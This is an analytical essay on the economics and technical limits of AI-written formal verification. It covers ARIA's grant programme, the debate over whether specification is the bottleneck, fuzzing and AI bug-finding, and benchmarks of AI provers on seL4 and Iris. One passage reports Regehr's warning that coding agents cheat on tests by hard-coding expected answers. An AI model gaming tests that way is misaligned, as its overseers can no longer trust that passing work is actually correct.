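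Each funded team must build a security-critical component that is ready for real use and supply machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The team must also state which attacks the proofs cover and what they assume. One of ARIA's examples is the part of an SSH server (the program through which administrators log in to remote machines) that handles data from people who have not yet logged in. An attacker may send this code any bytes, so the proof must cover every possible input. Another example is the software that tells each device on a private network which other devices it may contact. The proof would have to show that only authorised devices can find or reach one another, even when a device joins, changes its keys or loses access. ARIA turns down research prototypes with no route to real use, projects that produce only tools, and vague claims of assurance. Proposals are unlikely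 to win unless AI plays a central part. Teams keep ownership of their software but must publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can inspect them.

The teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify for six weeks, then an independent "red team" with full access to their work attacks the result for a week. In the last week, the teams study the red team's report and choose the next target. ARIA pays for the red team because a specification may be incomplete, a real attack may differ from the ones considered, and an assumption may prove false in use. It set aside £2 million to £3 million for the red team, nearly as much as the £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each building team. ARIA accepts that a checker removes the need to trust the AI system that wrote a proof, but it still wants checked work scrutinized. It lists proof checkers among the things worth verifying,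 because an AI system searching hard for proofs may accidentally find a flaw in the checker.

Computing could take nearly half of a £3 million grant. ARIA expects a typical team to have only two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each cycle. The schedule allows about seven cycles, so a team could spend up to £1.4 million on computing.

ARIA is now funding eight projects under the call, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. One of them is Keystone, a collaboration between Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. One member, Donaldson, had largely left formal methods for randomised testing because he could not get them to work on large systems. He now thinks AI may remove much of that difficulty. He expects it to help with long proofs, with the tools needed for real programming languages, and with the shortage of trained people. He is less hopeful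 about fully automatic verification, because no language model can reduce the number of states a program might be in. He also warns that computing costs are high and that only people with access to the best models will benefit.

Keystone aims to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. If this software fails, one customer's data may leak to another, or the service may stop for everyone. Donaldson chose this software partly because its specification is unusually clean for such a large system. A language model computes each next token (a word or piece of a word) as a fixed mathematical function of its weights (internal numbers) and the tokens so far. Fast serving software uses many shortcuts, such as storing earlier results and processing several customers' requests together, and the team wants to prove that none of them changes the answer. Success would be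 strong evidence that AI can help verify large, fast software, but weaker evidence about ordinary business software, for which no formula defines the right answer. Even for Keystone, the formula leaves out some requirements, such as a prompt answer.

ARIA estimates that a robust solution to attacks of this kind would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide, and describes that value as a public good. Unlike a public agency, a private developer usually cannot justify paying for benefits that go mostly to other people, so the grants are weak evidence that companies would buy the same work.

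### What would test each premise

The premises and assumptions can fail separately, and each calls for different evidence:

| Premise or assumption | What would test it |
|---|---|
| AI can write the proofs | How often AI systems succeed on real software, as opposed to exercises and short functions |
| AI-written proofs are cheap | The computing and expert time they take, including repairs when the program changes |
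| Writing proofs was most of the cost, and specification will stay cheap | Whether AI also reduces the work of writing specifications and getting them right |
| A checker makes AI errors harmless, and a proof saves human review | What can still be wrong after a checker accepts a proof, and who has to look for it |
| Run-time checks stay cheap | The time and computing needed to certify each action of an AI system before it acts |
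| The developer receives enough of the benefit | Who pays for proof today, and whether buyers, insurers or the law would make others pay |

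## The view that specification becomes the bottleneck

Even if AI wrote every proof correctly and at no cost, a person would still have to choose the theorem, because a proof checker can't determine what the customer wanted. People who hold this view expect that human work to set the price of verified software, however cheap proofs become.

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right. He gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed. An AI system could write a program for either reading and produce a valid proof that it is correct. A better prover wouldn't help, because only the user knows which reading was intended.

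Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, measured how much a correct specification helps an AI system. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from Python projects. Without a formal specification, the model resolved 85.0 per cent. When it first had to write one and verify its code against it, it did about as well, resolving between 83.8 and 85.6 per cent depending on the verification tool. With a correct specification supplied, it resolved 95.1 per cent on average. The supplied specification also showed the model which functions to change, but 6.9 percentage points of the gain remained after allowing for that. Only 56 per cent of the model's own specifications passed an audit, and most of those that failed correctly described only part of the required behaviour.

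These results support the view, with two reservations. First, the system that wrote the supplied specifications had seen the correct fix and the tests, so it had information that a developer starting from a bug report would have to work out. The experiment shows that this information is valuable, but not how much time or money it takes to get. Second, the auditors were language models, whose verdicts Ma and colleagues treat as evidence rather than proof.

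### Three costs

"Specification" can mean deciding what the program should do, writing that down formally, or modelling the environment in which the program runs. A file-compression library shows the difference. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes an experiment in which an AI agent rewrote the widely used library zlib in Lean and proved, in simplified notation:

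```
if size(data) < 1 GB,
then decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

The first difficulty is deciding what to specify. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy this equation without compressing anything. Somebody has to decide whether the output must be smaller, whether other programs must be able to read it, and what should happen when a file is damaged or malicious. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes tested the verified library with a 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes. The library crashed trying to reserve that much memory. The ordinary unzip program avoids this by comparing the stated size with the actual file. Nobody had proved anything about the part of the library that reads archives, and kirancodes classes the fault as a missing specification.

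Even when everyone agrees on the goal, the formal statement can be wrong or too weak. The theorem guarantees nothing about files larger than one gigabyte, a limit nobody had asked for. According to de Moura, the AI agent chose a bound that was enough to finish the proof, and a human engineer would probably have removed it. Lahiri gives a subtler example, a specification for finding the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it, because the specification didn't also require the result to include every element that occurs in both lists.

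The third cost is the model of the environment. The most serious fault that kirancodes found was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. When n is the largest 64-bit number, the sum is too big for 64 bits and wraps around:

```
24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which the machine stores as 23
```

The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes, and the program may then read far more data into them. The proofs about the library assumed that the runtime worked. Ruling out such faults would take a formal model of the runtime, and ideally of the operating system and processor beneath it. The original C version of zlib has a similar problem. According to Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), an AI model found bugs there that appear only when the operating system accepts data more slowly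 than the program sends it. A specification that treated writing to a file as a single step could not describe that situation.

The proofs worked for the code they covered. In about 106 million test runs, kirancodes found no memory errors in the verified code. Compression is also a favourable case, because a published standard already specifies most of what a zlib library should do.

For other software, deciding what a rule means can take longer than writing it formally. Suppose a company lets an AI agent spend at most $500 a day. The formal rule, that the day's payments must total no more than 500, takes one line. But the company has to decide whether a refund frees up room for another purchase, which time zone defines the day, and whether a subscription counts once or every month. It also has to account for the payment service, which may convert a foreign price at a later exchange rate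 or charge twice after a lost reply.

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a project at the company Runtime Verification that found a similar division of labour on commercial code. The team verified cryptographic components with help from two AI provers, which reliably handled routine steps such as simple arithmetic and case distinctions. People still designed the specifications, chose the mathematical abstractions, found loop invariants and decided what to assume about outside code. The evidence is thin, since it rests on two completed theorems and some informal trials. Better provers may also take over finding invariants, which is part of proving. They seem less likely to settle which assumptions about outside code are acceptable, a choice that Klaus and colleagues call a design decision.

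### Models that do not fit together

De Moura expects verified components to combine easily, because if each one comes with a proof against a shared specification, the whole is correct by construction. *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, an essay from the formal methods company Galois, argues that the shared specification is usually missing. Researchers have written dozens of incompatible formal models of the C language, computer memory and parallel programs. Proofs combine well within one family of tools but rarely across families.

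Suppose one team proves a C library correct using one model of memory, and another team proves correct a program that calls it, using a different model. To combine the two results, someone must show that the models agree wherever both proofs depend on them, or redo one of the proofs. AI could do much of that work. But if the models disagree, someone has to find out which one matches the real compiler and hardware, because neither proof shows this.

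Galois proposes building one shared model for each major programming language, extending down to the hardware, and expects AI to speed up the work. If that happens, the industry could pay most of this cost once and reuse the result. Until then, each project that combines tools has to pay to connect them itself. The essay estimates neither cost.

### The ceiling on savings

Let s be the share of a verified project's cost that goes on specification, including all three kinds of work. Suppose that the rest is proof and that AI makes proof k times cheaper. The new total, as a fraction of the old one, is:

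```
new total = s + (1 − s)/k
```

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the new total approaches s. The cost can therefore fall at most 1/s-fold:

| Specification's share of cost | Proof 10 times cheaper | Proof 100 times cheaper | Proof free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3-fold | 9.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 30% | 2.7-fold | 3.3-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |

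When proof accounts for 50 per cent of the cost, making it a hundred times cheaper instead of ten times cuts the remaining cost by only another 8 per cent. If the project has other costs that AI does not reduce, the total falls by less than the table shows.

For the developer of the invented component used earlier to gain, the $100,000 price of verification had to fall below $50,000 if the proof replaced all testing and review, or below $20,000 if it replaced none. If proof were free, verification would still cost $10,000, $30,000 or $50,000 at the table's shares of 10, 30 and 50 per cent. At 10 per cent, the developer would gain even if the proof replaced no testing or review. At 30 per cent, the developer would gain only if it replaced much of that work, and at 50 per cent would at best break even.

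Estimates of specification's share of the effort vary too much to show which row applies. Writing seL4's two specifications took about 2 per cent of the total effort, which would allow at most a 45-fold saving. Counting the Haskell prototype as specification too raises the share to 11 per cent and lowers the maximum saving to ninefold. Including later corrections to the specifications would lower it further, but the team's records don't separate them from the proof work. In CompCert, the definitions of what the programming languages mean make up about 10 per cent of the lines, although length is a poor guide to effort.

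*Seven Myths of Formal Methods* (Hall, 1990) reports that Rolls-Royce and Associates spent 7 per cent of its time on specification in a safety-critical project. When Hall's own company, Praxis, built a set of tools for software teams, about 30 per cent of the effort came before implementation. The Praxis team wrote no proofs, so its figure is closer to the share this early work would take if proofs took no effort than to its share in a traditional verified project.

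### Hall and Donaldson on difficulty

Hall thought specification was easy to learn. Z, the notation that Praxis used, requires only set theory and logic. He estimated that even people with little mathematics could learn those in less than a week, and the notation in another week or two. The Praxis specification ran to 340 pages and defined about 280 operations. Hall found that writing it forced the team to make useful decisions early. For example, one operation deletes a document produced by a task. The team had to decide what happens to a task that loses its last document, and chose to delete the task too. Hall thought an informal specification would probably have left that choice to whoever wrote the code.

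Donaldson answers that specification is harder than Hall says, and that most formal methods also require proofs or other demanding work. He doesn't elaborate on the first point, but one of his own projects, which didn't require a long proof, illustrates it. SPIR-V is a standard language that graphics software uses to pass programs to graphics chips. Its rules for branches and loops were complicated, ambiguous and in places not what their designers had intended. Donaldson's group and engineers at Google wrote a small formal model of the rules and compared it with the published text, the test suites, an existing checking tool and the judgement of experts. Each disagreement exposed a mistake in at least one of these. The group eventually found a new concept that made the rules much simpler, and it became part of the standard.

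Hall and Donaldson disagree less than they appear to. Hall's claim is about the mathematics, and he concedes that connecting it to the real world is the main difficulty, which he regards as a problem with any specification, formal or not. The SPIR-V work ran into this difficulty because nobody had a consistent account of what the rules should be. Specification can therefore be the bottleneck even if the notation is easy. Lahiri's example of the common elements also suggests that Hall was too optimistic about the notation, although automated tests caught the mistake in that example.

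Hall's claim that formal specification makes development cheaper is a bigger challenge to the view. He reasons that a mistake costs more to correct the later someone finds it. Praxis was more productive on its project than it normally expected to be. Hall admits that nobody had figures for the same software built with and without formal specification. His company also had an interest in the method. Even so, a competitor who writes no formal specification still has to find out what customers want. In *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods*, Hall later cited a Standish Group report that attributed half of all project failures to requirements problems. The competitive disadvantage is therefore only the extra cost of specifying formally, which may be much smaller than the whole cost of specification.

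### What would decide the matter

Kleppmann replies that writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand, but handwritten proof is the work that AI is supposed to remove. De Moura's comparison is more useful. He argues that a specification is easier to write than an optimised program. A slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one. For zlib, the AI agent's readable version is the specification, and work is under way to prove that a faster version always gives the same results. This saves a good deal of formal writing, but any mistake in the simple program will also be in the fast one.

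De Moura also points out that attempting a proof exposes wrong assumptions. Cheaper proof would then make specification cheaper too, and the ceiling would be higher than calculated. AI tools that draft specifications could raise it further. But a failed proof can expose only a conflict with something in the specification. A missing requirement, like the archive reader's, does not make any proof fail.

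Neither side has the figures to settle the dispute. In projects where AI writes the proofs, researchers would have to record the hours people spend deciding what the software should do, writing that down formally and modelling the environment. Those hours should include every change to the specification after proving starts or after users find a gap. A second team would have to build the same software without a formal specification, so that researchers could subtract the time any developer spends on requirements. Researchers would also need to trace later faults in both versions to their causes, since a team can spend less time on specification by leaving things out. The results would probably differ between a library with a published standard and business software whose customers are still deciding what they want, so the comparison would have to cover both.

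## The view that verified work will still lose to unverified work

Verified software could become far cheaper and still lose to unverified software, because AI is also making unverified software cheaper to write, test and search for bugs. Customers compare the products available now, regardless of how much proofs used to cost. The arguments for this view come mostly from advocates of software testing and critics of provable safety, some of whom would not accept the conclusion.

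### A worked example

Suppose one developer writes a program, while a rival writes the same program and also specifies it and proves it correct. The starting figures are roughly seL4's, with 2.2 person-years for the code and 12 for specification and proof. The split of the 12 into 1 for specification and 11 for proof is an assumption, as are all the savings from AI. The example leaves out testing, upkeep, run-time checks and losses from bugs.

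| Person-years | Code | Specification | Proof | Verified total | Unverified total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2.2 | 1 | 11 | 14.2 | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| Code 10 times cheaper, proof 20 times | 0.22 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.77 | 0.22 | 8.0 |
| Specification also 10 times cheaper | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 4.0 |

If AI makes code and proof cheaper but not specification, the verified program costs an eighth of what it did. Yet it now costs 8.0 times as much as the unverified one, up from 6.5 times. The reason is easiest to see in a formula:

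```
ratio = 1 + (specification + proof) / code
```

If AI cut the effort for code, specification and proof by the same factor, the ratio would stay at 6.5. It rises here because the effort for code fell tenfold, while the combined effort for specification and proof fell less than eightfold. For the verified program to take only twice as much effort as the unverified one, specification and proof would have to fall from 12 person-years to 0.22, a 55-fold reduction.

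The ratio can make the problem look worse than it is. The difference between the two totals fell from 12 person-years to 1.55, or from $2.4 million to $310,000 at $200,000 per person-year. A company that makes medical scanners might barely notice the extra $310,000. The ratio matters more to a company whose main expense is writing software, because a rival could write eight times as much unverified code in the same 1.77 person-years and offer customers more features.

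The comparison so far assumes that nobody checks the unverified code. If human review takes 1 person-year, the unverified program takes 1.22 person-years in total, still less than the verified program's 1.77. If review takes 2 person-years, the unverified total rises to 2.22, which is more than the verified one. The totals are equal when review takes 1.55 person-years, the same as specification and proof together. This comparison favours the verified program because it assumes that a proof replaces all human review.

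AI may also reduce the work of review. If it cut review from 2 person-years to 0.4, the unverified program would take 0.62 person-years in total, less than the verified program even if specification took little work. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much work it takes a developer to become confident in code that has no proof.

### Fuzzing as the rival method

Fuzzing, or randomised testing, runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watches for failures. Donaldson turned to it after years of work on GPUVerify, a tool for proving that programs for graphics chips (GPUs) have no data races. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory without coordinating and at least one writes to it. GPU programs run thousands of threads, but a race involves only two, so GPUVerify checked an arbitrary pair and made cautious assumptions about the rest.

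GPUVerify handled most of the real programs that Donaldson's team tried, but its SMT solvers were unpredictable. Simplifying a program could make its proof much slower for no apparent reason. When the tool failed to find a proof, its warning looked much like a report of an actual race, and the user had to work out whether the race was real.

Audiences kept asking Donaldson whether they could trust the compilers that translated the verified programs. An undergraduate in his group, Christopher Lidbury, built a fuzzer for compilers of OpenCL, a language for programming graphics chips, and it found more than 50 bugs. It raised no false alarms, and developers fixed the bugs.

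Fuzzing can also reduce the work of specification. The languages that describe how a graphics chip should draw a scene let different chips round numbers differently, so a program has no single correct image. Donaldson thought nobody could verify a compiler against such a loose specification. His group instead altered each program in ways that should not affect the image, such as adding code that never runs, and compared the two images. A large difference meant a compiler bug. The method, GraphicsFuzz, found bugs in every combination of graphics chip and driver the group tested. One bug let a malicious web page capture the contents of other browser tabs on a Samsung phone. Somebody still had to work out which changes were harmless, but that is much less work than specifying the right image for every program.

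The compiler researcher Regehr (2026) fuzzed a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude had written without a correctness proof. Two fuzzers from Regehr's research group each generated 101 test programs, and the compiler silently mistranslated 14 from one fuzzer and 5 from the other. Regehr reduced each failure to a few lines and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix it, with two established compilers for reference. After 11 fixes, he ran about 200,000 tests with each fuzzer and found no more mistranslations.

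That result puts a statistical limit on how often the fuzzer's programs still cause failures. If a fraction p of them did, n independent tests would all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. With 200,000 clean tests, Regehr could be 95 per cent confident that p was below about 1 in 67,000. The limit applies only to the kinds of program that the fuzzer generates, and an attacker can choose other inputs. A bug triggered by one test program in a billion would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of appearing in those tests.

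The fixed compiler also offers less than CompCert, whose proof covers every program it compiles. Regehr expects more bugs in parts of C that his fuzzers don't test, and the compiler does almost nothing to make programs run faster. But fixing it took 11 requests to an AI agent and some nights of computing, while CompCert needed 32,000 lines of proof. A customer who only wants a compiler that works on ordinary programs may not pay extra for CompCert.

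In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (2026), Regehr recommends giving coding agents as many automatic checks as possible while they work. A compiler written by Claude had passed a large existing test suite, but he later counted 34 mistranslation bugs in it. He thinks Claude would have avoided them if it had used two fuzzers from the start. He includes formal verifiers among the useful checks, so he doesn't treat testing and proof as strict alternatives. He also warns that agents cheat on tests, for example by writing the expected answers into the program. Fuzzers can miss security faults such as the misuse of a cryptographic library, and he advises against using AI-written code where security is critical. Fuzzing would therefore compete least well with verified software in security-critical uses, where buyers have the most reason to want a proof.

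### AI as a bug-finder

Language models can find some of the faults that fuzzers miss. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of FFmpeg, a widely used video library that researchers had fuzzed intensively for years. Several hundred runs of the model cost about $10,000 and uncovered several important vulnerabilities, including one that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000, or a tenth of a person-year at the rate used above, and produced several dozen findings.

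The search also works on existing software. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes how the Firefox team fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found in the browser. Mozilla says it cannot stop everything to rewrite decades of C++ code, even in a safer language. A verified browser would need a specification and a proof as well as the new code.

Mozilla expects cheap bug discovery to help defenders, because attackers have long profited from bugs that people could find only with months of expensive work. Schneier (2026) agrees in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, provided that developers can write patches and get them to users quickly. Ammann's objection that attackers can strike before a fix arrives applies wherever developers can't do this.

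The low prices also cover computing but not the time people spent confirming and fixing bugs. They come from Carlini and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, the company that sells the model. When they published, developers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. People had not checked most of them either, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. In the worked example, confirming and fixing bugs belongs in the cost of review, so that cost may fall more slowly than the price of finding bugs.

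A search also doesn't show when it has found the last bug. Mythos Preview found its 271 vulnerabilities after Mozilla had fixed the 22 that Claude Opus 4.6 found, so a program that passes today's search may fail next year's. Mozilla writes that the defects are finite and that it will be able to find them all. But it also warns that AI-written code may become too complicated for people to understand, and that bugs may then become harder to find as fast as the tools improve. A proof remains valid when a stronger model arrives, although it covers only the properties in the specification.

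### What a proof leaves out

A customer usually wants a good outcome, and a correct program is only part of that. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally checked that the lander's software would not fail because of internal bugs, but the check did not cover the parachutes, the atmosphere or a faulty transistor. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk.

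On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from about 50 per cent to about 40. For a mission worth $1 billion, that reduction would be worth $100 million, many times the cost of verifying seL4. The maker of a cheap drone might prevent more crashes by spending the verification money on better sensors.

Dickson's larger objection is to the proposal to prove things about the physical world. He argues that showing a new virus to be harmless would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. He also doubts that anyone could measure a body precisely enough to start such a simulation. He expects AI to help with proving, but much less with modelling and specification, where he thinks most of the difficulty lies. Even with a valid proof about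 a machine, a buyer would still not know whether the physical machine matched the one in the proof.

Several people replied that he had set the bar too high. One commenter pointed out that a proposal can address a narrower question, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can make certain known pathogens. Martinez Suñe noted that Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a limit on the probability of harm.

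Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be safe to rely on without being exact. For example, one could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, there is no need to simulate the body. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to address the problem of matching a proof to a machine. She also expects AI to help experts write models.

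These replies answer Dickson's claim that useful guarantees need an exact simulation, but they leave a competitive problem. Ammann acknowledges that the protein test would reject some helpful gene therapies. A company that applied the test would have to turn away customers who wanted those therapies, while a rival without it could serve them, unless the law required both to use it. In general, a more cautious model is easier to prove things about but rules out more work that would be profitable.

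Ammann also thinks the approach suits power grids, supply chains and other systems that science already describes well, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if developers used the most capable AI systems only where they could formally verify the results. If the fraction is small, a developer who accepted that limit would leave most of the market to others, even if proofs were free.

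In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing library Hypothesis, calls it "uncompetitive" to build verified software instead of generally capable AI. He doesn't expect explicitly written programs to outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, though he would happily use verified software wherever it performs as well. He offers no measurements to support this judgement, which contradicts Tegmark and Omohundro's conjecture that verified code can match a neural network.

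### The points in dispute

The worked example helps separate the disagreements. Each change below starts from the case in which the verified program takes 1.77 person-years and the unverified one takes 0.22 plus review.

| Point in dispute | Change to the example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Proof ability | AI can write only half the proof, and people write the rest | The verified program costs 7.0 |
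| Proof cost | Proof becomes free | The verified program still costs 1.22 |
| Specification cost | Specification becomes 10 times cheaper | Break-even review falls from 1.55 to 0.65 |
| Review saved | A proof replaces only half of human review | Break-even review rises from 1.55 to 3.1 |
| Run-time cost | The verified program uses 10% more computing, on a bill of $1 million a year | The verified route costs 0.5 more each year |
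| Willingness to pay | 100 customers share the cost of specification and proof | Each pays $3,100 extra |

Kleppmann expects AI to write the proofs cheaply and spare people from reviewing the code. Those who see specification as the bottleneck can accept all of that, because the verified program still costs 1.22 even if the proof is free. Those who expect unverified work to win can also accept that specification will be cheap, but they doubt that a proof will save much review once AI also tests and reviews ordinary code.

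If the unverified program needs 2 person-years of human review, the verified one is ahead by 0.45 person-years, but run-time cost could reverse that result, since 10 per cent more computing would erase the lead within the first year. Willingness to pay could outweigh every other item in the table, because some buyers insist on a proof and will not consider the unverified program at any price, and others cannot tell the two programs apart and will not pay even $3,100 for a proof.

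## How well AI writes proofs about real software

In the worked example, the verified program took 1.77 person-years when AI wrote the whole proof and 7.0 when people wrote half of it. A prover that handles only easy theorems would therefore do little to make verified work competitive. In 2026, AI systems re-proved large libraries of existing theorems and wrote a few sizeable verified programs. But in most of the experiments with existing theorems, people had already decided what to prove and divided the argument into small pieces, which is a large part of the work on any new program.

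### How an AI prover works

A proof assistant keeps track of the proof state, which consists of the goals that remain and the facts available for proving them. The author changes the state with commands called tactics. A tactic may split a goal into cases, simplify a formula or apply an earlier theorem. Take the theorem that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. A couple of tactics bring the proof to this state:

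```
known:    P,  Q
goal 1:   Q
goal 2:   P
```

A language model reads the proof state and proposes a step. If it tries to prove goal 1 with the fact P, the proof assistant rejects the step because goal 1 needs Q. A supervising program then returns the line that failed, the error message and the open goal, and the model tries again. Once it uses Q for goal 1 and P for goal 2, no goals remain and the kernel accepts the proof. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) explains its prover with a similar example. It stresses that the failing line and the open goal show the model what to fix, while a bare report of failure would be useless.

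The model can leave small goals to automatic tools, such as Isabelle's Sledgehammer. Sledgehammer picks out earlier theorems that look relevant, translates them and the goal into a simpler logic, and runs several solvers on the result. If a solver succeeds, Sledgehammer tries to turn its answer into a step that Isabelle can check. Other tools look for counterexamples, which are values that make a goal false. If they find one, the model can abandon that approach.

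Researchers have built provers around this loop in two main ways. One is tree search, in which the model proposes many possible next steps, the proof assistant runs them all, and a ranking rule picks the state to work on next. The model is given only the current state, so it can be small and fast, but engineers have to design the search and train the model on similar proofs. The other is to give a whole theorem to a general coding agent such as Claude Code, which reads the project's files, looks for similar proofs to imitate, writes a complete proof and revises it after each error. This approach needs a much stronger model but no special training.

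### Re-proving seL4's theorems

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, built a tree search for seL4. They first tried two general models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on a theorem with a three-line human proof. It states that if the kernel's memory contains no dangling pointers (pointers to objects that don't exist), then swapping two valid access rights creates none. Both models failed, even after several rounds of error messages. They misused a tactic designed for this kind of proof and cited lemmas that did not exist. (A lemma is a smaller theorem that helps to prove a larger one.)

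The researchers therefore trained two small models on seL4's own proofs. They replayed the proofs of about 26,000 theorems in Isabelle and recorded the state before each step, which gave them 181,887 examples of a state and the step that a human expert took next. The search then works as follows:

1. Take up to five promising states and ask the model for 128 possible next steps from each.
2. Run every step in Isabelle. If Isabelle rejects one, substitute a common tactic or a lemma with a similar name and try again.
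3. Discard states that duplicate others or have a counterexample.
4. Rank the remaining states and repeat.
5. If the search runs out of attempts, hand the 16 best states to Sledgehammer.

The ranking uses the probability that the model assigned to each step on the way to a state:

```
score = (log p1 + log p2 + ... + log pn) / n
```

Dividing by n keeps the search from always preferring short proofs. Four steps with a probability of 0.5 each have a combined probability of about 0.06, less than a single step with a probability of 0.1. The formula still ranks the four-step path higher because its steps are more probable on average.

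Discarding bad states saves a lot of work. For a theorem about when the sum of two machine numbers overflows, the model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2 per cent led to duplicate states, and 52.3 per cent of the remaining states had counterexamples, which left about 2,250 to explore.

With the larger of the two models, the system proved up to 77.6 per cent of the seL4 theorems in the test. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3 per cent, and two earlier systems based on language models proved less than 8 per cent. The system still proved more than two thirds of the theorems from parts of seL4 that were absent from its training data, so its success does not depend entirely on having trained on neighbouring theorems.

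However, the 77.6 per cent figure counts every theorem equally, and most of the theorems the system solved have short proofs. They account for 36.2 per cent of the lines in the human proofs. Based on the totals that He and colleagues report, the human proofs average about 3 lines for solved theorems and more than 15 for unsolved ones. The system solved about a fifth of the theorems whose human proofs are longer than 10 lines. If effort grows in proportion to proof length, as the seL4 group's records suggest, people would still have to do roughly two thirds of the work.

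He and colleagues also estimate that their system would save experts 79.8 per cent of the effort of writing proofs. (They gave 71.1 per cent in a preprint.) To get this figure, they supplied the opening lines of each human proof and measured how much the system needed before it could finish. But the calculation again counts a one-line proof as much as a fifty-line one, and nearly all of the estimated saving comes from theorems that the system could prove alone. In the same experiment, the system completed only 86 per cent of the proofs even when given the first nine tenths of each one.

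Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a simpler approach in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*. Their prover, AutoReal, writes a whole proof in one pass, without feedback from Isabelle on each step. To make up for this, they trained a small model on about 200,000 explanations of what individual steps in seL4's proofs accomplish. They tested it on all 660 theorems in a set of files, nearly all of which the seL4 project lists as important. AutoReal proved 51.67 per cent of the theorems with up to 256 attempts at each, and 37.12 per cent with up to five. It proved 13 of the 46 theorems in the file from the proof about seL4's C code.

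### Lemmas, invariants and other help from people

For each theorem, the researchers gave AutoReal the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used. It would not have this help on a new project. On a subset of 105 theorems, the trained model proved 57 with the help and 24 without it. Choosing the right lemmas from tens of thousands is evidently a large part of the difficulty.

The tree search had the same weakness. He and colleagues examined millions of attempted steps from failed proofs and found that about 60 per cent of the errors came from citing a lemma that did not exist or was not available at that point. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by searching earlier seL4 proofs for places where the proof state changed in a similar way and showing those steps to the model. Its success rates were up to 26 percentage points higher than those of earlier systems,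 although it used models as old as GPT-3.5. Better search should therefore reduce the need for human help.

AI proof writing would not remove all of the human effort, because in both of the large seL4 tests people had already written the theorem statements. These statements include the kind of invariants that took most of the effort in the first refinement proof, and finding an invariant means working out what to state as well as how to prove it. The tests began after experts had found the right invariants, corrected them when proofs failed, and broken the argument into thousands of lemmas. The tests therefore measure how much proof writing AI could take over within a finished design, not how much of seL4's 11 person-years of proof it would have saved if the team had started with only the code and a specification.

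Both seL4 tests used models with at most 7 billion parameters (internal numbers), far smaller than the leading models of 2026. He and colleagues leave using a leading model as an agent to future work, so their result probably understates what the best AI systems could now do on seL4.

### A general agent on concurrent programs

Kan and colleagues tested a general agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, on a different set of proofs. The proofs were for lemmas from Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. These lemmas are hard to prove because the reasoning must hold for every order in which the threads might take their steps. The researchers deleted each human proof but left the lemma's statement, the surrounding definitions and the available libraries. The agent had up to 30 retries for each lemma, all in the same session, so it could learn from its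 earlier mistakes.

They also tested it on RustBelt, an Iris-based proof that parts of Rust's standard library are safe; on reglang, a library about regular languages; and on an unfinished translation of Iris into Lean. The agent eventually proved every lemma:

| Library | Lemmas | Proved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, four core modules | 4,257 | 79.2% |
| RustBelt | 217 | 73% |
| reglang | 318 | 75.5% |
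| Lean translation of Iris, three files | 72 | 90.3% |

Earlier provers based on language models had proved only about one in eight of the reglang theorems. The agent could also write long proofs, which the tree search on seL4 had failed to do. Kan and colleagues report that it reliably wrote proofs of more than 200 lines, whereas the open model Kimi K2.6 often failed once a proof passed about 50 lines.

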